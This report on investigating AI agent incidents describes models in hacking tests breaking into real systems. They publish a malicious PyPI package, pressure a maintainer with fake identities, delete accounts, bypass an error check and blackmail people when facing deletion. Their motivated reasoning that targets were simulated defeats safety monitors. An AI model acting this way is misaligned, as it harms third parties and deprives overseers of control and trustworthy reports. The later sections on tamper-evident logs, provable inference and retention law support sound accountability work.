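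In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve secret information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models also ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic's released models have, so the incidents do not show how often a product in public use would do the same. The same methods of investigation can also be used on products if someone has kept the records and the model.

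| Model | What it did | How it described the target in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems after its own target shut down, then stopped when it recognised a real company | Simulated, until the end |
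| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine after trying and failing to abandon an impossible task | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* revised this account. It says Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. It attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning interpreting evidence in whatever way favours carrying on.

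### What changed Anthropic's account

Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed each tool result to a separate copy of the model, without the earlier history. These copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

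Anthropic then restarted the model just before it committed to the PyPI plan, editing the latest evidence, for example by adding real or fake certificate information. When the evidence pointed to a real system, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at around 45%. If the model had followed the plan because it believed it was in a simulation, casting doubt on that belief should have reduced the attacks.

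When Anthropic added a blunter line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped the model in 90% of runs if it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns since reading it. Without a reminder, the model never stopped.

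Interviewing the model was less reliable. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers shortly after it committed to the plan, but in almost none by the time it published the package. It was twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% against 13%) when the question described the answer as a private note the operators would not read.

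Anthropic also used a tool that turns the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, into written descriptions. Of 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning, 44 (19%) had descriptions suggesting that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this evidence as weak. The descriptions can contain made-up details, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool suggests this by mistake. The edited replays are a better reason to doubt the July account, though they do not prove that Mythos 5 knowingly wrote something false.

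Replay can also support a model's stated reasons. Opus 4.7 had written that its target was real but part of the exercise. When Anthropic added a registration record showing that the target company had existed for years, the model engaged with the company's systems in about 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and most of those runs involved only harmless reading of public pages and data. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it seemed to have permission, as its reasoning had suggested.

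### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the person in charge of the project's code into approving it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

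According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of the 43 it made in total. This percentage is not a reliable measure of how often the model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. In a replay, every run can start from the same point without any contact with the others.

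In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from the point just before it submitted the malicious code. They gave it a compacted summary of its work so far and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. A simulator without internet access supplied the tool results. They ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

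| What the summary contained | Runs in which Mythos 5 continued the attack |
|---|---|
| No added statements | 25 of 25 |
| 16 statements that the target or the internet was real | 25 of 25 |
| The same 16, and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | 3 of 25 |

Telling the model that its target was real therefore did not lower the attack rate. Yet with about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time, when the team asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Samples of 25 are small, but the effect of the explicit ban is too large to be chance. The true attack rate is probably between 3% and 31% with the ban and at least 86% without it.

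Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing an attack as continuing it when they calculated the 100% figure. In all of their experiments, they also used neutral wording in place of the original summary's references to real people as "personas" and parts of the real environment as a "sim". Mythos 5 kept attacking without those misleading words, but the experiments cannot show how much the words had contributed to the original attack.

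Anthropic separately replayed the AISI incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs started from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Two teams therefore found that Mythos 5 had a strong tendency to attack in this incident.

One plain line stopped the original plan in Anthropic's PyPI replay, while 16 statements had no effect in AISI's. The position of the evidence may explain the difference. Anthropic put the line in the latest tool result, but AISI put its statements in a summary that moved further back in the conversation with every turn. The scope reminders lost much of their effect in a similar way. However, the two incidents involved different tasks, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

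### Mistake or misalignment?

Researchers call this kind of investigation model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes misalignment, where a system knowingly violated the user's intent, from a mistake, where it caused harm without realising. The distinction affects the remedy. If an agent deletes monitoring code out of confusion, a filter that asks for approval before destructive commands should be enough, but an agent that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter.

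It is hard to tell why a system acted, because many motives can produce the same action. The essay lists ten cases of alarming behaviour with less sinister explanations. In one, models that faced deletion blackmailed people. This looked like self-preservation, but the prompt had told the models to consider what the situation implied for their ability to keep pursuing their goals. Without that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

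A test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, shows how researchers can narrow down a model's motive. They asked it to add an automatic error check to some software, but existing errors blocked the change. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, and its reasoning sometimes included the remark that fixing them would be a lot of work. Kimi bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as the researchers would expect if its motive was to avoid effort. They then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose a narrower review more often after bypassing the check, so they found no substantial evidence that it was trying to hide what it had done. They add that the model might have recognised the test.

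Mythos 5 does not fit either definition neatly. It had evidence that its target was real, but kept reasoning to the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although human programmers use such files too. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the situation was simulated, and therefore supported carrying on. The team calls this motivated reasoning and suspects that training rewarded it, but did not have the information about training needed to check. Anthropic, which had that information, found no single root cause.

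Such reasoning can mislead software as well as people. Anthropic tested monitors that look for reckless behaviour in a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's claim that nothing was real. If a company had kept only the monitor's label, its record would have shown a harmless exercise.

### Does replay explain a single act?

Replay shows what a model tends to do, but it may not explain why the model did one thing once, which is what an injured person wants to know. In one run, for example, the internal research model recognised a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The transcript alone would have made the model look careful, but the replays suggest that the company was lucky the model stopped when it did.

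Anthropic also tested what the decision depended on. The model never stopped when the company name was fictitious, and it always stopped when Anthropic wrote an opening to its reasoning that said the situation was real. The real name therefore seems to have been necessary but rarely sufficient. Rerunning the model, however many times, cannot show why the name was sufficient on that occasion, because part of the reason may be the random choice of a token.

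The 5.5% figure covers only ten actions, so the model could still have stopped later. If each further stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance (1 − 0.945¹⁰) of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

The objection has less force when one change has a large effect. In the insurance case, the model refused the claim in 90 of 100 runs with the approved-plumber rule and 5 of 100 without it. If deleting the rule never turns an approval into a refusal, about 5 of the 90 refusals would have happened anyway, and the rule was necessary for the other 85. The probability that the rule was necessary for any one refusal is then 85/90, or 94%. If the model had refused 80 times without the rule, the probability would be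 only 10/90, or 11%.

In practice, the results also depend on the investigator's choices. Mythos 5 acted outside its test environment in roughly 74–89% of runs from an early point in the transcript, but in about 45% from a point nine actions later. In another of Anthropic's tests from that later point, which scored only the next turn, the rate was about 77%. A company that wanted a reassuring number could choose the starting point that produced one. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. An investigator could guard against selective results by fixing the starting point, the edits and the scoring before the first run.

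Newer models may also detect that they are in a replay. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it was too aware of the simulation. In a separate test with 100 invented scenarios, its reasoning described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. A model that detects fake tools may behave differently than it would with real tools that can do damage.

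### Whoever controls the weights controls the evidence

All these experiments require the model's weights or the cooperation of someone who holds them. AISI could turn off the filters and read the models' full reasoning because it had an arrangement with the developers. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI incident, so anyone can check what the model wrote. But iTnews reports that Mythos 5 is available by invitation only, so most readers cannot check how often it would do the same. Studying activations requires even deeper access. Anyone with the full record can attempt a replay if the model is open-weight.

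The evidence can also disappear when a developer retires a model. Developers withdraw older models because running them uses computers that newer ones could use. A person who discovers a wrongful decision two years later may find that the model that made it is no longer available.

A newer model is a poor substitute for the original in a replay. Anthropic ran several models from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the PyPI plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. If only the newer models had been available, a replay would have made the attack look like a fluke.

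In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Storage is a small part of the cost, since a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one hard disk. But the commitment is voluntary and may not cover unfinished versions, such as the early Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident. Keeping the weights also does not oblige a company to run them for an outsider.

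A developer could let outsiders direct a replay without handing over the model's weights, which are valuable and would be dangerous if leaked. The investigator would choose the starting point, the edits and the number of runs, and the developer would return every output. In the insurance case, 200 short runs might settle whether the rule about approved plumbers caused the decision. The claimant would still have to trust that the developer had loaded the right model and returned all the results.

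## How can an outsider tell that a record is complete and unaltered?

Someone who disputes an AI system's decision usually has to rely on a copy of the record that the other side prepared. Cryptography can show whether anybody changed a record after a certain time, and can sometimes show which model produced an answer. It helps much less with events that nobody recorded.

### From a hash to a witness

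A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. Even a tiny change to the input gives an unrelated hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

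In the insurance case, the vendor could hash the agent's transcript on the day of the refusal and send the hash to the insurer. If the vendor handed over the transcript months later, the insurer could hash it again and compare the two hashes, which would differ if even a comma had changed.

Logs grow over time, so software often links their entries in a hash chain. Suppose the claims agent's log has four entries:

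1. The agent opens the claim.
2. The agent requests the plumber's report.
3. The document store replies "file not found".
4. The agent refuses the claim.

The first link in the chain is the hash of entry 1. Each later link is the hash of the previous link joined to the next entry. If someone changes entry 3 to "report delivered", links 3 and 4 change, and anyone who kept the original link 4 can detect the edit. But to check entry 1 against link 4, they need to see every later entry, which in a real log would include other customers' claims.

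A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. Software hashes the four entries separately to get A, B, C and D, and then hashes them in pairs, with H standing for the hash function:

AB = H(A, B)

CD = H(C, D)

root = H(AB, CD)

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the vendor provides the entry and two hashes, D and AB. The checker hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get the root. If the result matches the root she already had, the entry is the one the vendor committed to. She learns nothing about the other entries if the software added a random number to each before hashing. Without that number, she could guess a short entry such as "claim refused" and check whether its hash was D.

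Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 1,000,000 entries needs about 20 hashes (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000,000 is 19.9), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

The vendor could still change entry 3 and recompute the whole tree in a fraction of a second, and the new tree would be internally consistent. The vendor therefore has to give the root to an outside party before anyone has a reason to edit the log. For example, it can send the root to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature proves that the root existed by that time, and the service never sees the log.

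An outside witness keeps the latest root of the log's Merkle tree and accepts a new root only with a short proof that the new log contains the old one unchanged. Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that identify websites, has used Merkle trees for this kind of check since 2013. The witness needs little storage, since one root an hour for a year takes up about 280 kilobytes.

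The claimant herself could be a witness if the refusal letter carried a signed hash of the transcript. If the vendor later showed her an edited version, she could detect the change by checking it against the hash. This would work even if she did not know the vendor existed when the letter arrived, but somebody would still have to keep the transcript.

### What a matching root leaves open

If a log matches a root that a witness received at 10:00 on 2 March, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries under that root since 10:00. The vendor could have edited them before then. A vendor that sends its root only at midnight can edit the day's entries until midnight.

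| Gap | What narrows it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An event never reached the log | Sequence numbers from a gateway that every tool call must pass through | The agent acts by a route that avoids the gateway |
| An entry was false when the software wrote it | A second log held by another party | Both logs repeat the same false information |
| The holder shows different logs to different people | Witnesses who compare the roots they received | The holder controls the witnesses |
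| The holder deletes or withholds an entry | The root and the number of entries, which prove that something is missing | Nobody can recover the text from its hash |

Sequence numbers work only if the party with a motive to hide an event cannot control the numbering. If the gateway numbers the calls 1 to 4 and the vendor produces only 1, 2 and 4, call 3 is clearly missing. But if the vendor's own software assigns numbers just before it saves each entry, it can skip an event and number the rest without a gap.

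The second gap matters for agents that can falsify their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face intrusion. A Merkle tree would preserve a false entry, but another log can expose it. If the agent's log contains "file not found" but the insurer's document store recorded a successful delivery at the same second, one of them is wrong. An investigator can't tell which from the comparison alone, but knows where to look. Comparing logs is most useful when the two holders have opposing interests. The insurer and its vendor may not, if both would rather blame the customer.

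A dishonest vendor could also keep one log for its auditor and another for the insurer, each with a valid tree. If the vendor signs every root, the auditor and insurer can expose this by comparing the roots they received. Two different signed roots for the same log at the same length prove that the vendor was deceptive.

### Standards for agent logs

The standards in use mostly describe what to put in a log and leave its protection to whoever runs the system. OpenTelemetry's draft format for AI calls includes no instruction to hash log entries or send a root hash to anyone. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but does not prescribe a tamper-evident format. A vendor could comply with both and still be able to edit its log unnoticed.

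The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has worked on an architecture called SCITT that comes closer. A company signs a statement and submits it to an append-only log, which returns a signed receipt that others can check. Its designers intended it for software supply chains, but a statement can be about anything, including an agent's transcript. Individuals have also sent the IETF drafts for hash-chained agent logs. Anyone may submit a draft, so these have no official standing.

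### Proving which model answered

A model's name in a log entry proves only that some software wrote it there. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the name could be wrong because a routing service secretly substituted another model to save money, or because an attacker tampered with the text on its way to the user. The quality of the answer doesn't reliably show which model produced it, and replay is open to the same doubt.

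Trusted hardware offers one solution. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which a security chip measures each stage of a server's start-up and reports a hash of the result. Another server compares this hash with the one for approved software and releases the decryption keys only if the two hashes match. Anthropic designed this mainly to protect users' data and its own model weights, but the same kind of report, called remote attestation, can show an outsider what code is running. It can also identify the model, but only if the check covers the weights.

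*AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that modern processors and some AI chips already support remote attestation, and that developers have their own reason to want verifiable outputs, since these would also expose tampering by insiders. But an outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the building. Not all AI chips fully supported the necessary features in 2025, and Anthropic said it would meanwhile rely on its computing suppliers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines from one another.

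The other solution is a cryptographic proof of inference, which needs no trust in the hardware. Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve in November 2026. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that shows a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of one exact set of weights. For each request, the provider then produces a proof that the reply came from running the committed model on the prompt. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights.

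The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) report the overhead listed in the project's performance guide.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, which covers roughly 16 million requests |
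| Proving, on one H100 graphics processor | 111 tokens a second for 24 requests together; 17 for a single request |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Graphics-processor time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

At these rates, a provider would need about 107 H100s running around the clock to prove a million full-length requests a day, and would produce almost 19 terabytes of proofs. Proving a random 1% would take about one H100. If the provider could not predict which requests would be picked, an auditor checking that 1% would almost certainly detect the substitution of a cheaper model in 5% of requests.

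These proofs have quickly become faster to produce. The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* describes an earlier system that took 15 minutes per proof for models of up to 13 billion parameters. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best proofs of this type were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that another system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model.

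Speed is now one of several obstacles. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, while an agent's transcript can run to millions. It works only on mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token. It also proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic and often choose tokens at random. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way. None matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position, although no one had swapped the model. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a check that tolerates some differences and gives less assurance.

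The software also needs checking. The team wrote mathematical proofs of the protocol's security in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, along with a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier's results matched the reference verifier's on every test, but the fast verifier has no formal guarantee. Help Net Security notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so people still have to compare them. Anthropic has not announced that it uses FlashProve in its commercial services.

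Methods that need less computation give weaker assurance. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) hashes some of the numbers inside the network in a way that tolerates small rounding differences, so that a checker who runs the same model can detect a changed model or prompt. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) has the provider commit to the whole computation in a Merkle tree and then reveal a few parts that the checker picks. As a rough illustration, if 5% of the committed values are wrong, a check of 50 random ones will miss them all about 8% of the time. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, the same check will miss the error more than 99% of the time. CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, similarly has providers of open-weight models commit to each answer and open it for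 audit later, while still using their normal servers.

Such a proof would show the insurance claimant that a certain model, given a certain prompt, produced the refusal. But the vendor could remove the rule about approved plumbers from the prompt, run the model again, and prove that exchange instead. The proof would be valid even though the exchange never happened on 2 March. To rule this out, the vendor would need to have given a witness a hash of the original prompt and reply at the time. The claimant would also need to get the model's commitment from someone other than the vendor, since Ticong points out that a customer who takes the identifier from the service under test has no independent way to know which model it belongs to.

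### Content Credentials and who signs them

Provenance metadata uses hashes and signatures for pictures, sound and video. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded in 2021 by Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others. Its metadata, called Content Credentials, lists how somebody made or edited a file and includes a hash of the content. The camera maker or software company signs the credentials with a private key. A viewer's software can then check that the content still matches the hash and that the signer's certificate comes from an approved issuer.

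A file's credential shows who vouched for the file's history, but that history may still be wrong. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its camera-signing service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign an image it had not taken. A camera that works correctly can also sign a genuine photograph of a fake picture on a screen.

The metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many websites remove it when they compress an upload. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. The same month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, published an audit based on 516 test posts of AI-generated content on several major platforms. The platforms correctly labelled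 about 30% of the posts. Both tests measured only what viewers could see, so a platform may have read the metadata without displaying it. The tests also predate the marking laws that took effect in 2026.

### Watermarks and who can detect them

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. Google's SynthID watermarks an image by changing its pixels in ways that a detector can identify but people cannot see.

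A text watermark works by influencing the choice of words. In a simple scheme that researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding text divide the possible next tokens into two halves, "green" and "red", and the model slightly favours green. Ordinary text is about half green. The probability that 140 of 200 tokens are green by chance is less than one in ten million. For 14 of 20, the same proportion, it is about 6%, which is far too high to accuse anyone. Short messages are hard to identify, and paraphrasing a long one can remove the watermark. SynthID's text watermark uses a more elaborate version of this idea.

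Only someone with the right key and detector can check for a watermark. Google has released the code for its text watermark, but it runs the image detector itself. People can upload a picture to its Gemini app to ask whether it carries Google's SynthID watermark, but they cannot repeat the test independently. Keeping the detector private makes the watermark harder to remove, because a forger who had the detector could keep editing an image until the mark disappeared. It also means that Google would control the test in a dispute with the company.

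A detected mark can also mislead. If the claimant used Google's AI tools to brighten a real photo of her kitchen, the photo could carry the SynthID watermark, and an insurer might take that as proof that she invented the damage.

### What the EU and California require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The requirement covers text, images, audio and video, as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input are exempt. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose this to the people who see them. The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, with a later deadline for generators already on the market.

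California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, after lawmakers postponed it in 2025. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure that gives the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer the public a free tool for detecting their own content, which partly addresses the problem of private detectors. From January 2027, large platforms must let users inspect provenance data and must not knowingly remove it where keeping it is feasible. From 2028, camera and phone makers must give buyers of new devices the option to embed provenance data in their recordings.

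Neither law would make the insurer's refusal letter easy to trace in California, because the letter is text. In the EU, a mark in the letter might show that AI wrote it, but it would not show what the agent had read.

### Why a missing mark proves nothing

Suppose the insurer suspects that the claimant's photo of the burst pipe is AI-generated, but finds no mark on it. The claimant may have taken a real photo with a phone that doesn't sign its pictures, or sent it through an app that removed the metadata. But a forger could also make an unmarked photo by using an open-weight generator with the watermark switched off, so the insurer can't tell from the missing mark whether the photo is real.

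The insurer learns little from a missing mark, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 10% of the photos it receives are AI-generated, 60% of those were marked when they were generated, and 70% of the marks are lost before the photos arrive. Of every 1,000 photos, 100 are AI-generated, and only 18 of those still carry a mark. If no real photo carries a mark, the unmarked photos are the other 82 AI-generated ones and the 900 real ones. The chance that an unmarked photo is AI-generated is therefore 82 in 982, or 8.4%, barely lower than the 10% chance for any photo the insurer receives.

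The original file from the claimant's phone would be better evidence, especially with a valid signature and other photos from the same minute. The insurer could also ask the plumber what the pipe looked like.

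## How long must records be kept, and what speaks for deleting them?

A hash can show that somebody altered a transcript, but it doesn't help if the company has already deleted the transcript. Some laws set a minimum period for keeping records of AI systems, but data protection law favors deleting them, because most contain information about people.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act's record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The only insurance uses listed are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so the Act would not have required anyone to keep the transcript of the burst-pipe claim.

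Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, meaning the company that sells the system under its own name, to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* describes the matching duty for deployers. Both duties cover only logs that the company controls. A developer that only supplies the underlying model is usually not the provider of the high-risk system, so it can keep deleting its copy of the prompts after 30 days.

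Documents about the system must be kept longer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* requires providers to keep technical documentation and quality-management records available to national authorities for ten years. The ten years run from the system's launch, not from a particular decision. If a vendor launches a screening tool in 2028 and an employer still uses it in 2037, the vendor could discard the documentation in 2038.

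Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report such an incident as soon as it finds a likely link to its system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

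The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps preserve the version an investigator would need for a replay. The protection is narrow, because the provider needs only to inform the authorities, not get their consent. The wording also covers only alterations made as part of an investigation, so a routine update may fall outside it, and it does not mention deleting logs.

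### Which dates apply after the 2026 changes

In July 2026, the EU postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets the new dates.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Logging, six-month retention and ten-year documentation for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
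| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Reports of serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

The date for incident reports comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The reporting duty probably covers few systems so far, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The Commission's guidance on reporting was due by August 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft that September.

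The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. New copies of an exempt system are exempt too. An employer could therefore buy a screening tool in 2029 that has no logging duty, because the vendor launched it in 2027 and has not changed its design. Few AI agents stay the same for that long, since developers retire old models, but vendors may argue that a new underlying model is not a significant change. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

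Under the same regulation, the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, can order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance, and can fine a company that disobeys. This power could matter more than the six-month rule. A complaint can prompt the Office to act, but its authority mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It could stop OpenAI from deleting records of ChatGPT, but it usually couldn't stop a small vendor from deleting records of an agent built on OpenAI's model. National authorities supervise the vendor. The Office may use the information it collects only to enforce the Act, so a person with a private claim could not count on receiving it.

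### Duties in the United States

California has the clearest retention rule. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have required employers that use automated systems in employment decisions to keep the data from those systems for four years, including the inputs and results. If someone files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over.

Two other state laws cover developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour reporting limit and is due to take effect on 1 January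 2027.

These laws are of limited use to someone with an ordinary complaint. Every incident on SB 53's list involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, might not qualify. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through California's public records law. SB 53 requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years, but it sets no minimum period for transcripts.

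### How much must a log contain?

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires logs to record events that help identify risks and monitor the system. It lists specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. Logs for these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

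Even this list omits the people whom the system scanned but did not match. If a police camera wrongly matches ten men and ten women to a list of suspects, the errors look evenly spread. But if it scanned 20,000 men and 5,000 women, the error rate was four times as high for women (0.2%) as for men (0.05%). Nobody can calculate these rates from a log that covers only matches. Chappidi and colleagues cite a real case in which British police deleted the images of people whom their system did not recognise. The deletion protected those people's privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

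For recruitment, the Act gives no such list. In the typical screening system that Punzi and colleagues describe, software extracts information from a CV, converts it into numbers, compares these with the job description, scores the applicant and draws up a shortlist for a human recruiter. If the log contains only the final score, nobody can tell whether the applicant was a poor match or the software missed ten years of experience because the CV had an unusual layout. An investigator would need the extracted information as well as the original CV.

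Technical standards may settle some of this. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* explains that the planned European standard will cover how companies choose which events to log and which events deployers need for monitoring. The draft went out for formal comment on 28 May 2026 (CEN, *prEN 18229-1*, 2026) and was not yet final in June (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). Companies have until at least December 2027, but those designing systems now have to guess how much detail regulators will expect.

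### Would the log outlast the dispute?

Suppose a French employer's screening agent rejects a woman on 2 March 2028. The employer may delete the log six months later, on 2 September. French law gives her five years from when she discovers the discrimination to sue, so she could sue in 2032 over a decision whose log was deleted in 2028. People often discover discrimination only by comparing their experiences, which can take much longer than six months.

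The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and the retention period must be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. A regulator could argue that an employer should keep a recruitment log for as long as an applicant can sue. But the employer initially chooses the period, and a court might rule on that choice only after the log has been deleted.

California's rule better matches the time allowed for complaints. A rejected applicant generally has three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, and the employer must keep the data for four years. For police reports, the state instead requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. A similar rule for hiring would require an employer to keep the log for as long as it keeps the rejection on file.

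These rules don't entitle the applicant to read the log. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but not to show them its logs. The 2026 regulation lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documents through the national authority that supervises the system. The applicant would have to persuade one of these bodies to ask. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles her to a copy of her own personal data, which could include parts of the log if it still exists.

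### The case for deleting records

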